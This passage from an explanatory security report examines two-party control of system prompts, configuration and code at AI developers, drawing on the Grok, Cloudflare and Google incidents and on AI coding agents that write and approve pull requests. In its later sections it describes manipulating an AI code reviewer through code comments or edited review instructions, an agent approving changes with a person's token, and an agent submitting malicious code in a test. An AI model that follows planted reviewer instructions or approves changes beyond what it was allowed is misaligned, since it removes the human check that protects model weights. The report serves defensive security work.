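Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in November that xAI's public repository included the system prompts for Grok 4, the bot on X and several other products. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none for their frontier systems. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps, but reportedly leaves out the descriptions of the tools the model can use.

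There is little public evidence about the other two promises. xAI doesn't appear to have described the extra checks or shown that they work, and an incident in July 2025 raises doubts about the monitoring. Late on 7 July, an update to code that fed into the Grok bot restored instructions that xAI had stopped using. Grok posted antisemitic replies, and the update stayed live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI said it noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July. If the monitoring team was in place, it either didn't notice the problem overnight or couldn't stop the bot quickly.

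The July incident also showed that the published prompts were incomplete. One of the lines that xAI blamed told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". According to Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, this line had never appeared in the published history. Staff updated the repository by hand, and Willison recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically when deploying it. xAI published the corrected prompt afterwards and put further changes on GitHub the following week, according to Willison's *14 posts tagged “grok”*.

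Even an up-to-date file may differ from what the model receives. Grok's published prompt is a template with sections that appear only if search or memory is turned on. Two such switches give four possible prompts, and ten would give 1,024. Other programs can also add text to the prompt, as happened in July.

A dishonest company could also publish one prompt and use another. AI Futures Project expects ordinary corporate law to deter this, because regulators and investors punish explicit lies, and it also proposes protections for whistleblowers. These measures are a reasonable answer to deliberate deception by a company's leaders, but they don't help against one employee who changes the running prompt but not the published file, since the company may not know that its statement has become false. To catch that change, the company has to compare the published prompt with the one it serves.

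### An outage caused by a setting

Mistakes in configuration can also spread faster than mistakes in code. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had an outage on 5 December 2025 that Cloudflare (2025) documented in detail:

1. Engineers were raising a size limit in Cloudflare's firewall to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular web framework. They introduced this change gradually.
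2. They noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the new limit. Customers didn't depend on the tool, so they decided to turn it off.
3. They turned it off through the global configuration system, which reaches every server within seconds and had no gradual rollout.
4. The new setting triggered a bug that had sat unnoticed in older code for years. Websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic began to return errors.
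5. Engineers reversed the change, and service recovered about 25 minutes after the outage began.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the company's software releases had to pass several gates as they went first to employees and then to growing shares of customers. The system reversed a release automatically if something went wrong. Configuration changes skipped this whole process. Google had a similar outage in June 2025. Willison (2025) quotes Google's explanation that new code had passed a region-by-region rollout because nothing exercised the faulty part. Two weeks later, policy data with blank fields spread worldwide within seconds and triggered the fault.

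Requiring a second approval might not have prevented the Cloudflare outage. The engineers followed an established procedure, and a colleague would probably have agreed that turning off an unused testing tool was harmless. The outage is much better evidence for staged rollout than for two-party review, but serving settings need both.

By spring 2026, Cloudflare had built a system called Snapstone that packages configuration changes and releases them in stages, with automatic rollback. Cloudflare says most of its internal configuration changes no longer reach the whole network at once. However, Cloudflare (2026) reports that an attempt to automate a manual configuration task, as part of the same programme, caused another outage in February 2026.

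### One prompt change under two-party control

Suppose the AI developer in the running example gets complaints that its chatbot's answers are too long. The engineer wants to add the line "Keep answers under 100 words" to the system prompt. The change could pass through five controls:

1. **Configuration as code.** The prompt is a file in a protected repository. She opens a pull request, and her colleague sees the new line in the template and in the finished prompts that users most often get. He approves the final revision.
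2. **Approval in the configuration service.** The service that sends settings to the servers accepts the prompt only with evidence of both people's agreement, then signs it. Servers reject any prompt without a valid signature, so a person who edits the database directly achieves nothing.
3. **An admission check.** The cluster rejects a server whose startup flags name a different prompt file, a different configuration service or a mode that skips signature checks.
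4. **Staged rollout.** Employees get the new prompt first, followed by 1% of users, 10% and finally everyone.
5. **Comparison with the approved version.** A separate program keeps checking that the servers use the prompt that both people approved.

Some settings have to stay in a console, for example because the safety team adjusts a classifier threshold several times a day. The console can hold each edit until a second person approves the exact value. It should also show the reviewer the edit's effect, which is hard to judge from the value alone. If someone proposes raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, the console could show that the change would have reduced yesterday's blocked requests from 4,000 to 300.

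Staged rollout limits the damage from mistakes that both people miss. If the chatbot gives 600,000 answers an hour and the company needs half an hour to notice a fault, a faulty prompt affects 300,000 answers when sent to everyone, but only 3,000 at the 1% stage.

Small losses of quality take longer to notice. In April 2026, Anthropic added a similar instruction to Claude Code, its coding agent, limiting final responses to 100 words. InfoQ (2026) reports that weeks of internal testing had shown no decline, but broader tests later found a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic removed the line after four days. Users' complaints had been hard to interpret because this change and two earlier faults each affected different traffic at different times.

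Suppose the engineer's line reduced the share of tasks the chatbot completes from 70% to 67%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need to score about 3,800 tasks with the old prompt and as many with the new one. A 1% stage that lasts a few minutes may not produce that many scored tasks. BestHub's *Claude’s Official Report Reveals Three Quality Degradation Issues and Fixes*, a secondary summary, lists the controls Anthropic promised afterwards. They include testing prompts separately on each model, removing lines one at a time to measure their effect, and waiting longer between stages.

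### Detecting configuration drift

Configuration drift is a difference between the settings a company approved and the settings its servers use. It can come from tampering, but also from a server that missed an update or an engineer who forgot to undo a temporary fix.

In the simplest test, each server reports the hash of the settings it has loaded, and the checking program compares it with the hashes of the approved versions. During a rollout, both the old and the new prompt are valid, so the program also needs a record of which version each server should have.

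Comparing files would have missed a fault like Grok's in July, where another program supplied the unwanted text. The company therefore also has to check the finished prompt:

```
for a random sample of requests:
    take the approved template for that server
    fill it in with the recorded switches and values
    compare the result with the text the model received
    if they differ:
        alert the security team
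        return the server to its last approved settings
```

The recorded values need limits too. If the template has a field for the user's name and the program accepts any text there, someone could insert a paragraph of instructions and the comparison would still succeed.

Sampling works better here than in an audit of code changes, because an unapproved prompt usually affects many requests. A sample could still miss a change aimed at a single user, so the hash check should cover every server. As with independent rebuilds, different people must administer the checking program and the system it checks.

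### Urgent safety fixes

Waiting for a second approval can also do harm. If users discover a trick that makes the chatbot give 20 dangerous answers a minute, a five-minute wait for a reviewer allows 100 more, and waiting for a reviewer who is asleep could allow thousands.

A rule that lets a single person make the system stricter but never looser doesn't work well for prompts, because it's hard to define "stricter". The February line in Grok's prompt was a restriction, added by someone who reportedly thought it would help, and it censored criticism of the company's owner. Cloudflare's engineers turned off a tool during urgent security work and broke a large part of the network.

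Letting the on-call engineer act alone is safer if she can take only actions that two people have already approved and tested. For example, she could return to an earlier prompt, switch off web search or take the chatbot offline. The company should remove earlier prompts from her options once it knows they are unsafe, or she could reintroduce an old vulnerability while fixing a new one. A second on-call person would still need to approve any new wording, but she can switch off the affected feature while he reviews it.

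If nobody else answers, a breakglass procedure can let one person publish new prompt wording alone, with an alarm and a deadline for review. If the deadline passes without a review, the system could switch off the affected feature until someone reviews the fix. The new wording shouldn't expire at the deadline, because that would bring back the danger it was meant to stop.

The approval system also has to keep working during an emergency. Cloudflare found that its access controls had slowed its engineers in both of its late 2025 outages, partly because some security tools depended on the network that had failed. It built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services and practised using them with more than 200 people in April 2026. It also made emergency access available to more people, which speeds up repairs but lets more accounts bypass the normal process.

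A server that can't reach the configuration service needs a default. Cloudflare now keeps the last settings known to work and, if there are none, often lets traffic through unchecked. An AI developer can likewise fall back to the last system prompt known to work. For a safety classifier that guards against weapons instructions, refusing requests is probably the better fallback, even though honest users would lose service until someone repairs it.

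## AI coding agents as authors and approvers

Two-party review is meant to involve two people, but hosting platforms enforce it by counting accounts. This used to be a problem mainly when someone controlled a second account or a bot. It now affects everyday work, because engineers delegate much of their programming to coding agents, which are AI systems that write code and open pull requests with little human help. Anthropic says Claude writes about 80% of the company's merged code. GitHub also now lets an AI system give a required approval, so a change can have an author and an approver on record even though only one person, or nobody, has read it.

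### Counting the people

Suppose the engineer asks an agent to add another data centre to the weight server's list of permitted services. The agent edits the file and opens a pull request. The table shows how many people have agreed to the code in this case and in similar ones.

| Who wrote the change | Who asked for it | Who approved it | People who agreed to the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Engineer | The same engineer | One |
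| Agent | Engineer | Her colleague | Two if she also read the code, otherwise one |
| Engineer | Nobody | Agent | One |
| Agent | Engineer | Another agent | One if she read the code, otherwise none |
| Agent | An automatic schedule | Her colleague | One |

Only the setup in the second row can meet SLSA's Source Level 4. Under that level, a robot never counts as one of the two required people, even if its changes are exempt from review.

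Even in the second row, only one person may have agreed to the actual change. When an engineer writes a line herself and proposes it, she shows that she agrees to it. If she only tells an agent to "add the new data centre", she has agreed to a goal, and the agent might reach it by permitting a far wider range of addresses than she intended. If she doesn't read the result, her colleague is the only person who has agreed to that range.

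Adding agents as authors or approvers doesn't increase the number of people involved in a change. A company can require both the requester and the reviewer to confirm the exact revision, but it can't observe whether they read the code.

### GitHub's rules for Copilot

GitHub Copilot includes an agent that opens pull requests when someone gives it a task. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, that person's approval of the pull request doesn't count towards the required number of approvals, so another reviewer has to approve it.

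The rule doesn't make the requester read the code, though. Requiring two approvals instead of one would be safe, but hers still wouldn't count, so two other people would have to review the change. The company could instead write its own status check that passes only after she has confirmed the final revision.

A reviewer can also become a requester, because GitHub lets people ask Copilot for changes by mentioning it in a comment on its pull request. Suppose the colleague asks it to add one more address, Copilot pushes the edit, and he approves. He didn't open the pull request or push the last commit, so the usual restrictions wouldn't apply to him, yet he may be the only person who agreed to that address. GitHub's guide doesn't explain whether his approval would count. For a sensitive repository, the safe rule is not to count approvals from anyone who gave the agent instructions on that pull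 request.

GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* explains that GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor, so workflows don't run on its changes until a person allows them. Repository administrators can turn this protection off to get test results sooner, but the weight server's repository should keep it on because a workflow may have access to secrets.

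Copilot reviews code as well as writing it. By default its approval doesn't count towards the number of approvals required, but since 1 September 2026 administrators have been able to make it count. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* describes the feature, which is in public preview. Administrators can control it for a whole enterprise, an organisation or a single repository, and can limit it to certain file paths.

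If a branch requires one approval and the feature that counts Copilot's approval is on, an engineer can write a change, get Copilot's approval and merge without another person seeing it. An enterprise administrator can keep the feature off everywhere, so that no repository administrator can turn it on for a single merge.

When new commits are pushed, GitHub cancels a human reviewer's approval only if an administrator has turned on stale approval dismissal. GitHub says that new commits cancel Copilot's approval "just like a human reviewer's", so a repository that accepts Copilot's approval should have that setting on.

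It is unclear whether Copilot's approval can count on a pull request that Copilot itself wrote. In August, GitHub (2026) extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests opened by bots, including its own agent. A few days later, its announcement about approvals didn't mention this case. GitHub's ban on approving one's own pull requests would block Copilot only if the agent and the reviewer share an account. A company can test this on a harmless change. Until then, it should assume that an engineer could ask Copilot for code, get Copilot's approval and merge the result without another person reviewing it.

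GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced in November that administrators can use GitHub's API to manage review settings and identify Copilot's output. A script that checks whether a second person approved each merge could use the API to exclude Copilot's approvals.

### Agents that use a person's account

GitHub can apply its Copilot rules only to work it can identify as Copilot's. Many agents run on an engineer's own computer with her access token, so GitHub attributes everything they do to her.

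If a coding agent uses a developer's token to open a pull request in her name, a colleague still has to approve it, so the main harm is an inaccurate record of who wrote the code. The danger is greater when the agent can approve changes. Suppose her colleague asks her to review his change, and her agent approves it with her token while she is at lunch. The platform records two people, but only he has agreed to the change. An agent with access to two people's tokens on a shared machine could both propose and approve a change.

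When an engineer tells one of the company's own bots to write code, the platform may count her approval of that code, as it may when a workflow opens the pull request.

Even researchers looking for agents have trouble recognising them. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found account names unreliable as evidence, because some agents use a bot account while others use a person's login and add a line of text identifying themselves. The researchers set aside 38% of about 4.6 million pull requests that seemed to come from agents, for lack of firm evidence. Most of those had only a branch name to suggest an agent, and some were probably ordinary human work.

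Each agent should have its own account, which can push to the agent's own branches and open pull requests but can't approve, merge or change settings. The system that starts the agent should record who asked for the task, so that the merge rule can ignore that person's approval. The agent's credentials should expire when the task ends.

People's approvals also need protection from agents. The token on an engineer's computer shouldn't permit approvals, and approving a change should require something an agent can't do, such as touching a hardware key. GitLab's option to make users re-enter their password when they approve would also help, provided the agent can't read the password.

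Giving a coding agent its own identity doesn't add a second person to the review, because the engineer still decides what the agent works on, and anyone who can edit its standing instructions can influence all its changes. But without a separate identity for the agent, the platform can't distinguish its approvals from those made by people.

### How often people review agents' changes

Judging by public repositories, a lot of AI-assisted code reaches the main branch without visible review. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul et al., 2026) compared pull requests from popular open-source projects over the same periods and counted those with no comment or review from anyone except AI bots and the person or program that opened the pull request.

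| Merged pull requests | Number | No feedback from another person |
|---|---|---|
| Opened by a bot account | 4,751 | 1.7% |
| Opened by a person working with an agent | 19,263 | 79.0% |
| Opened by a person without an identified agent | 140,042 | 19.8% |

In the study's counts, 86.8% of AI-assisted changes from "non-owners", people who had no earlier code in the project, merged without explicit review (11,817 of 13,618). The study's summary lists this figure as approximately 80%, which is close to the 79.0% counted for all contributors. Non-owners' AI-assisted changes merged after about four hours on average, compared with nearly four days for changes from non-owners who worked without an agent.

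The low figure for bot accounts is less reassuring than it looks, because when a bot opens the pull request, the engineer who gave it the task counts as another person. Much of the feedback could come from that engineer.

Missing feedback also doesn't prove that nobody read the code, because a maintainer can read a change and merge it without commenting. Gao and colleagues suggest that people may use agents mostly for easy tasks, but didn't test this. They measured ownership just before each project's first AI-assisted pull request, so a "non-owner" could be a maintainer who joined later.

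*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that 77.5% of merged agent pull requests were merged by their submitter, compared with 57.6% of human ones. Someone else may have approved those changes first, so the difference only hints that agent pull requests get less independent review. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites work by Duma and colleagues in which most AI-generated pull requests received no human review.

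Projects tend to merge either all agents' pull requests automatically or none of them, and more mature projects lean towards none. The changes merged automatically are usually small. Maintainers also seem to take more care where the stakes are higher. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites research in which agents' security-related changes were merged less often and took longer to review.

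Review is worth the effort. Of 475 merged agent pull requests in *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), 214 were revised before merging. The revisions fixed functional bugs in 102 of them, about a fifth of all the merged pull requests. Human-written pull requests needed revision nearly as often, so these figures support reviewing all code but don't show that agents write worse code. Human review can also stop deliberate harm. In an August 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a human maintainer rejected an agent's malicious code.

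AI systems sometimes review AI-written code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified 2.83 million agent pull requests on public GitHub between January 2024 and April 2026, and found an AI review on 248,641 of them (8.8%). Copilot was a reviewer on 95.7% of the Copilot pull requests that had an AI review. These reviews were not necessarily approvals, and the data couldn't show whether a person had also reviewed the change.

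None of these figures describes an AI developer. Companies may have strict approval rules for their private repositories that hobby projects lack, or their engineers may feel more pressure to merge quickly. Anthropic's 80% figure measures who writes the code, and it would be the same whether two people read every line or nobody did.

### How much AI reviewers find

The case for letting an AI system approve changes depends partly on how many faults it catches. Zhou and Carderera de Diego (2026), in *ReviewBench*, introduced GitHub's test for this. Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026) describes how it works:

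1. GitHub chose 219 pull requests from 187 public repositories in 19 programming languages, with fewer tiny changes than usual.
2. It collected possible faults from human reviewers, later corrections to the code, analysis tools and AI models.
3. It merged duplicates and judged each fault against a common set of criteria, which produced an answer key.
4. An AI judge compares each reviewer's findings with that key.

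The two main measures are recall, the share of known faults that the reviewer finds, and precision, the share of its findings that are real. A reviewer that comments on every line could have high recall and very low precision.

GitHub reported on 30 November 2026 that, with a budget of $3 per review, the best single-model setup found 61.3% of critical bugs, while a combination of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 found 66.2%. The post, reproduced in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026), also includes measurements of Copilot's three levels of review on real pull requests.

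| | Lite | Balanced | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewers | Four | Three, plus one to check their findings | Eight, plus one to check their findings |
| Precision | 69% | 75% | 73% |
| Recall | 57% | 61% | 67% |
| Median cost | $0.19 | $1.18 | $7.90 |
| Median time | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 12 minutes |

Even the most thorough level therefore misses about a third of the known bugs. The true share is probably higher, because GitHub estimated recall by comparing Copilot's findings with those of other agents and people, which leaves out any bug that all of them missed. GitHub tested Max only on reviews within GitHub and Microsoft.

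Models scored much lower on a different benchmark, also called ReviewBench. Hollon (2026) built it for LangChain, a company that makes tools for AI agents, and describes it in *Evaluating code review agents with ReviewBench*. It contains 64 faults that trusted reviewers had found in LangChain's own code, and the strongest models found about 30% of them.

The difference probably comes from the kind of fault. In one of LangChain's examples, a database query fetched and deleted a record without checking which customer owned it. The query looks normal unless the reviewer knows that every query in this codebase must include that check. A wrong entry in the weight server's list of permitted services would be similar, because the line itself doesn't show that a group of machines shouldn't have the weights.

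Hollon gave the models only basic instructions, and one model did substantially better on a subset of the tasks when given a more detailed prompt. An AI developer might therefore get better results from an AI reviewer by including its own rules in the prompt.

Both benchmarks use faults from ordinary development. They don't measure how often an AI reviewer catches a change that someone designed to get past it, which is what matters most for protecting weights.

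### The case for counting an AI approval

Agents can produce more code than people can read. If a team merges 1,000 changes a week and each takes a colleague 15 minutes to review, review takes 250 hours, or about six people's full working week. At GitHub's average cost of $9.27 per Max review, reviewing every change would cost $9,270. GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, already accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the platform, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*.

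Somebody still has to check the findings of an AI review. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) mentions the security company Forescout's study of networking software, in which automated analysis took about 10 hours and validation about 80 more. Researchers confirmed 99 of 312 possible vulnerabilities. Forescout was searching existing software, and a typical pull request would leave far less to check.

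An AI reviewer is also more consistent than a human in some ways, because it doesn't get tired or hesitate to criticise a senior engineer. But it may find a bug on one run and miss it on the next, which is why GitHub runs several reviewers at once.

The best argument for accepting AI approvals is that they could replace careless human ones. A colleague who approves in two seconds catches nothing, and people may be especially careless with code from agents. GitHub's guide to reviewing agent pull requests cites a January 2026 study, *More Code, Less Reuse*, which found that agents' code contained more redundancy than human code, yet reviewers felt better about approving it. An AI reviewer with 67% recall could easily be better than an inattentive person at finding ordinary bugs.

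### The case against

An AI reviewer may share the author's blind spots. GitHub's post gives a formula for several independent reviews. If each finds a bug with probability p, the chance that at least one of n reviews finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each review has a 60% chance of finding a bug, three independent reviews will find it 94% of the time. GitHub saw diminishing returns after the third run, because some bugs are hard for a given model to flag no matter how many times it runs. Suppose a model can't detect 30% of bugs and has a 60% chance of finding each of the others. One review would find 42% of all bugs and three would find 66%, but additional reviews could never raise the total above 70%.

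A model that reviews its own code may miss the same bugs it missed when writing it. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* (2026) reports that GitHub built a reviewer called Rubber Duck to address this. When a Claude model does the work, a GPT model criticises it. According to GitHub, the second opinion closed 74.7% of the performance gap between Claude Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus. GitHub measured success at programming tasks, so the result shows that a different model can help but not how much it improves security. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose a more direct test, in which researchers plant known flaws and compare reviewers that use the model that wrote the code, a related model and an independent one.

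Text in the change can also influence an AI reviewer. An author might add a code comment claiming that a security team has already approved an unusual address. People can fall for such claims too, but they can ask the security team. According to GitHub's documentation in May 2026, Copilot took its review instructions from the branch under review, so that teams could test new instructions before merging them. An author could therefore change Copilot's instructions in the pull request it was reviewing. To prevent this, the reviewer should take its instructions from the protected branch. If the platform doesn't allow that, any change to the instruction files should need approval from two people.

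An insider can also test malicious changes before submitting one. Showing a colleague ten versions would make him suspicious, but she may be able to run the same AI model on them privately. If each version had an independent one-in-three chance of getting through, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − (2/3)^10, or about 98%. The official review might still catch the version she chose, since results vary between runs, but a measured recall of 67% is a poor guide to how often the model would catch an attacker who can practise.

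Finally, an AI approval leaves no second person to hold responsible, because whoever configured the AI reviewer never agreed to the specific change. A colleague who approves malicious code can be questioned, disciplined or prosecuted, which gives him a reason to refuse. An insider who needs his approval has to deceive or recruit him, and either could expose her. With an AI reviewer, she only has to get a program to accept her change.

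The arguments in favour show that AI review finds bugs cheaply, which is a good reason to use it on every change, but not that it can stop a determined insider from acting alone. GitHub's guide from May advised using automated review as a filter before human review, not as a replacement, according to @IT's Japanese summary, *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026). Less than four months later, GitHub let administrators make it a replacement. Anthropic's code review product for customers doesn't approve pull requests, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic introduces Claude Code Review*.

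### Choosing which changes need two people

One compromise is to add AI review to human review without changing the approval rule. The AI reviewer comments first, the requester fixes what it finds, and her colleague then reads the cleaner change. This still involves two people and probably catches the most bugs. The main risk is that the colleague relies on the AI reviewer's verdict, especially as GitHub now puts Copilot's assessment of whether a change is ready to approve at the top of every review. For the weight server, he could read the change before opening that comment.

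Another option is to let an AI approval count for low-risk files. This saves the most time, but one person can then change those files without a second person's approval. The company therefore shouldn't describe them as under two-party review or claim Source Level 4 for the branch.

The company should choose low-risk files by what the code can reach, not by file type. A canteen menu page may be low-risk if it runs under an identity with no access to sensitive data. A shared date-formatting library isn't low-risk if the weight server imports it, because its code would then run with access to the weights. Rules based only on file paths can't make this distinction, but the admission check can enforce it by starting a job under the weight server's identity only when two people have approved all the company's own code in the image.

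Sensitive changes would still need two people, in addition to AI review. These include changes to the weight server and everything it imports, training code for release runs, system prompts, workflow files, and the rules for branches and deployment. They also include changes to the agents' own instructions and the AI reviewer's settings, because one person who could edit those alone could influence many later changes. When an agent writes a sensitive change, the engineer who asked for it and a colleague who gave the agent no instructions should each confirm the final revision.

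If 5% of the team's 1,000 weekly changes are sensitive, 50 need this treatment. If each of the two readers spends half an hour on a change, the reviews take 50 hours a week instead of 250, and each reader has twice as long for the changes that could expose the weights. The saving depends on keeping the sensitive code small. If half of the company's software can read the weights, the team would have to restrict that access first or find people to read 500 changes a week.
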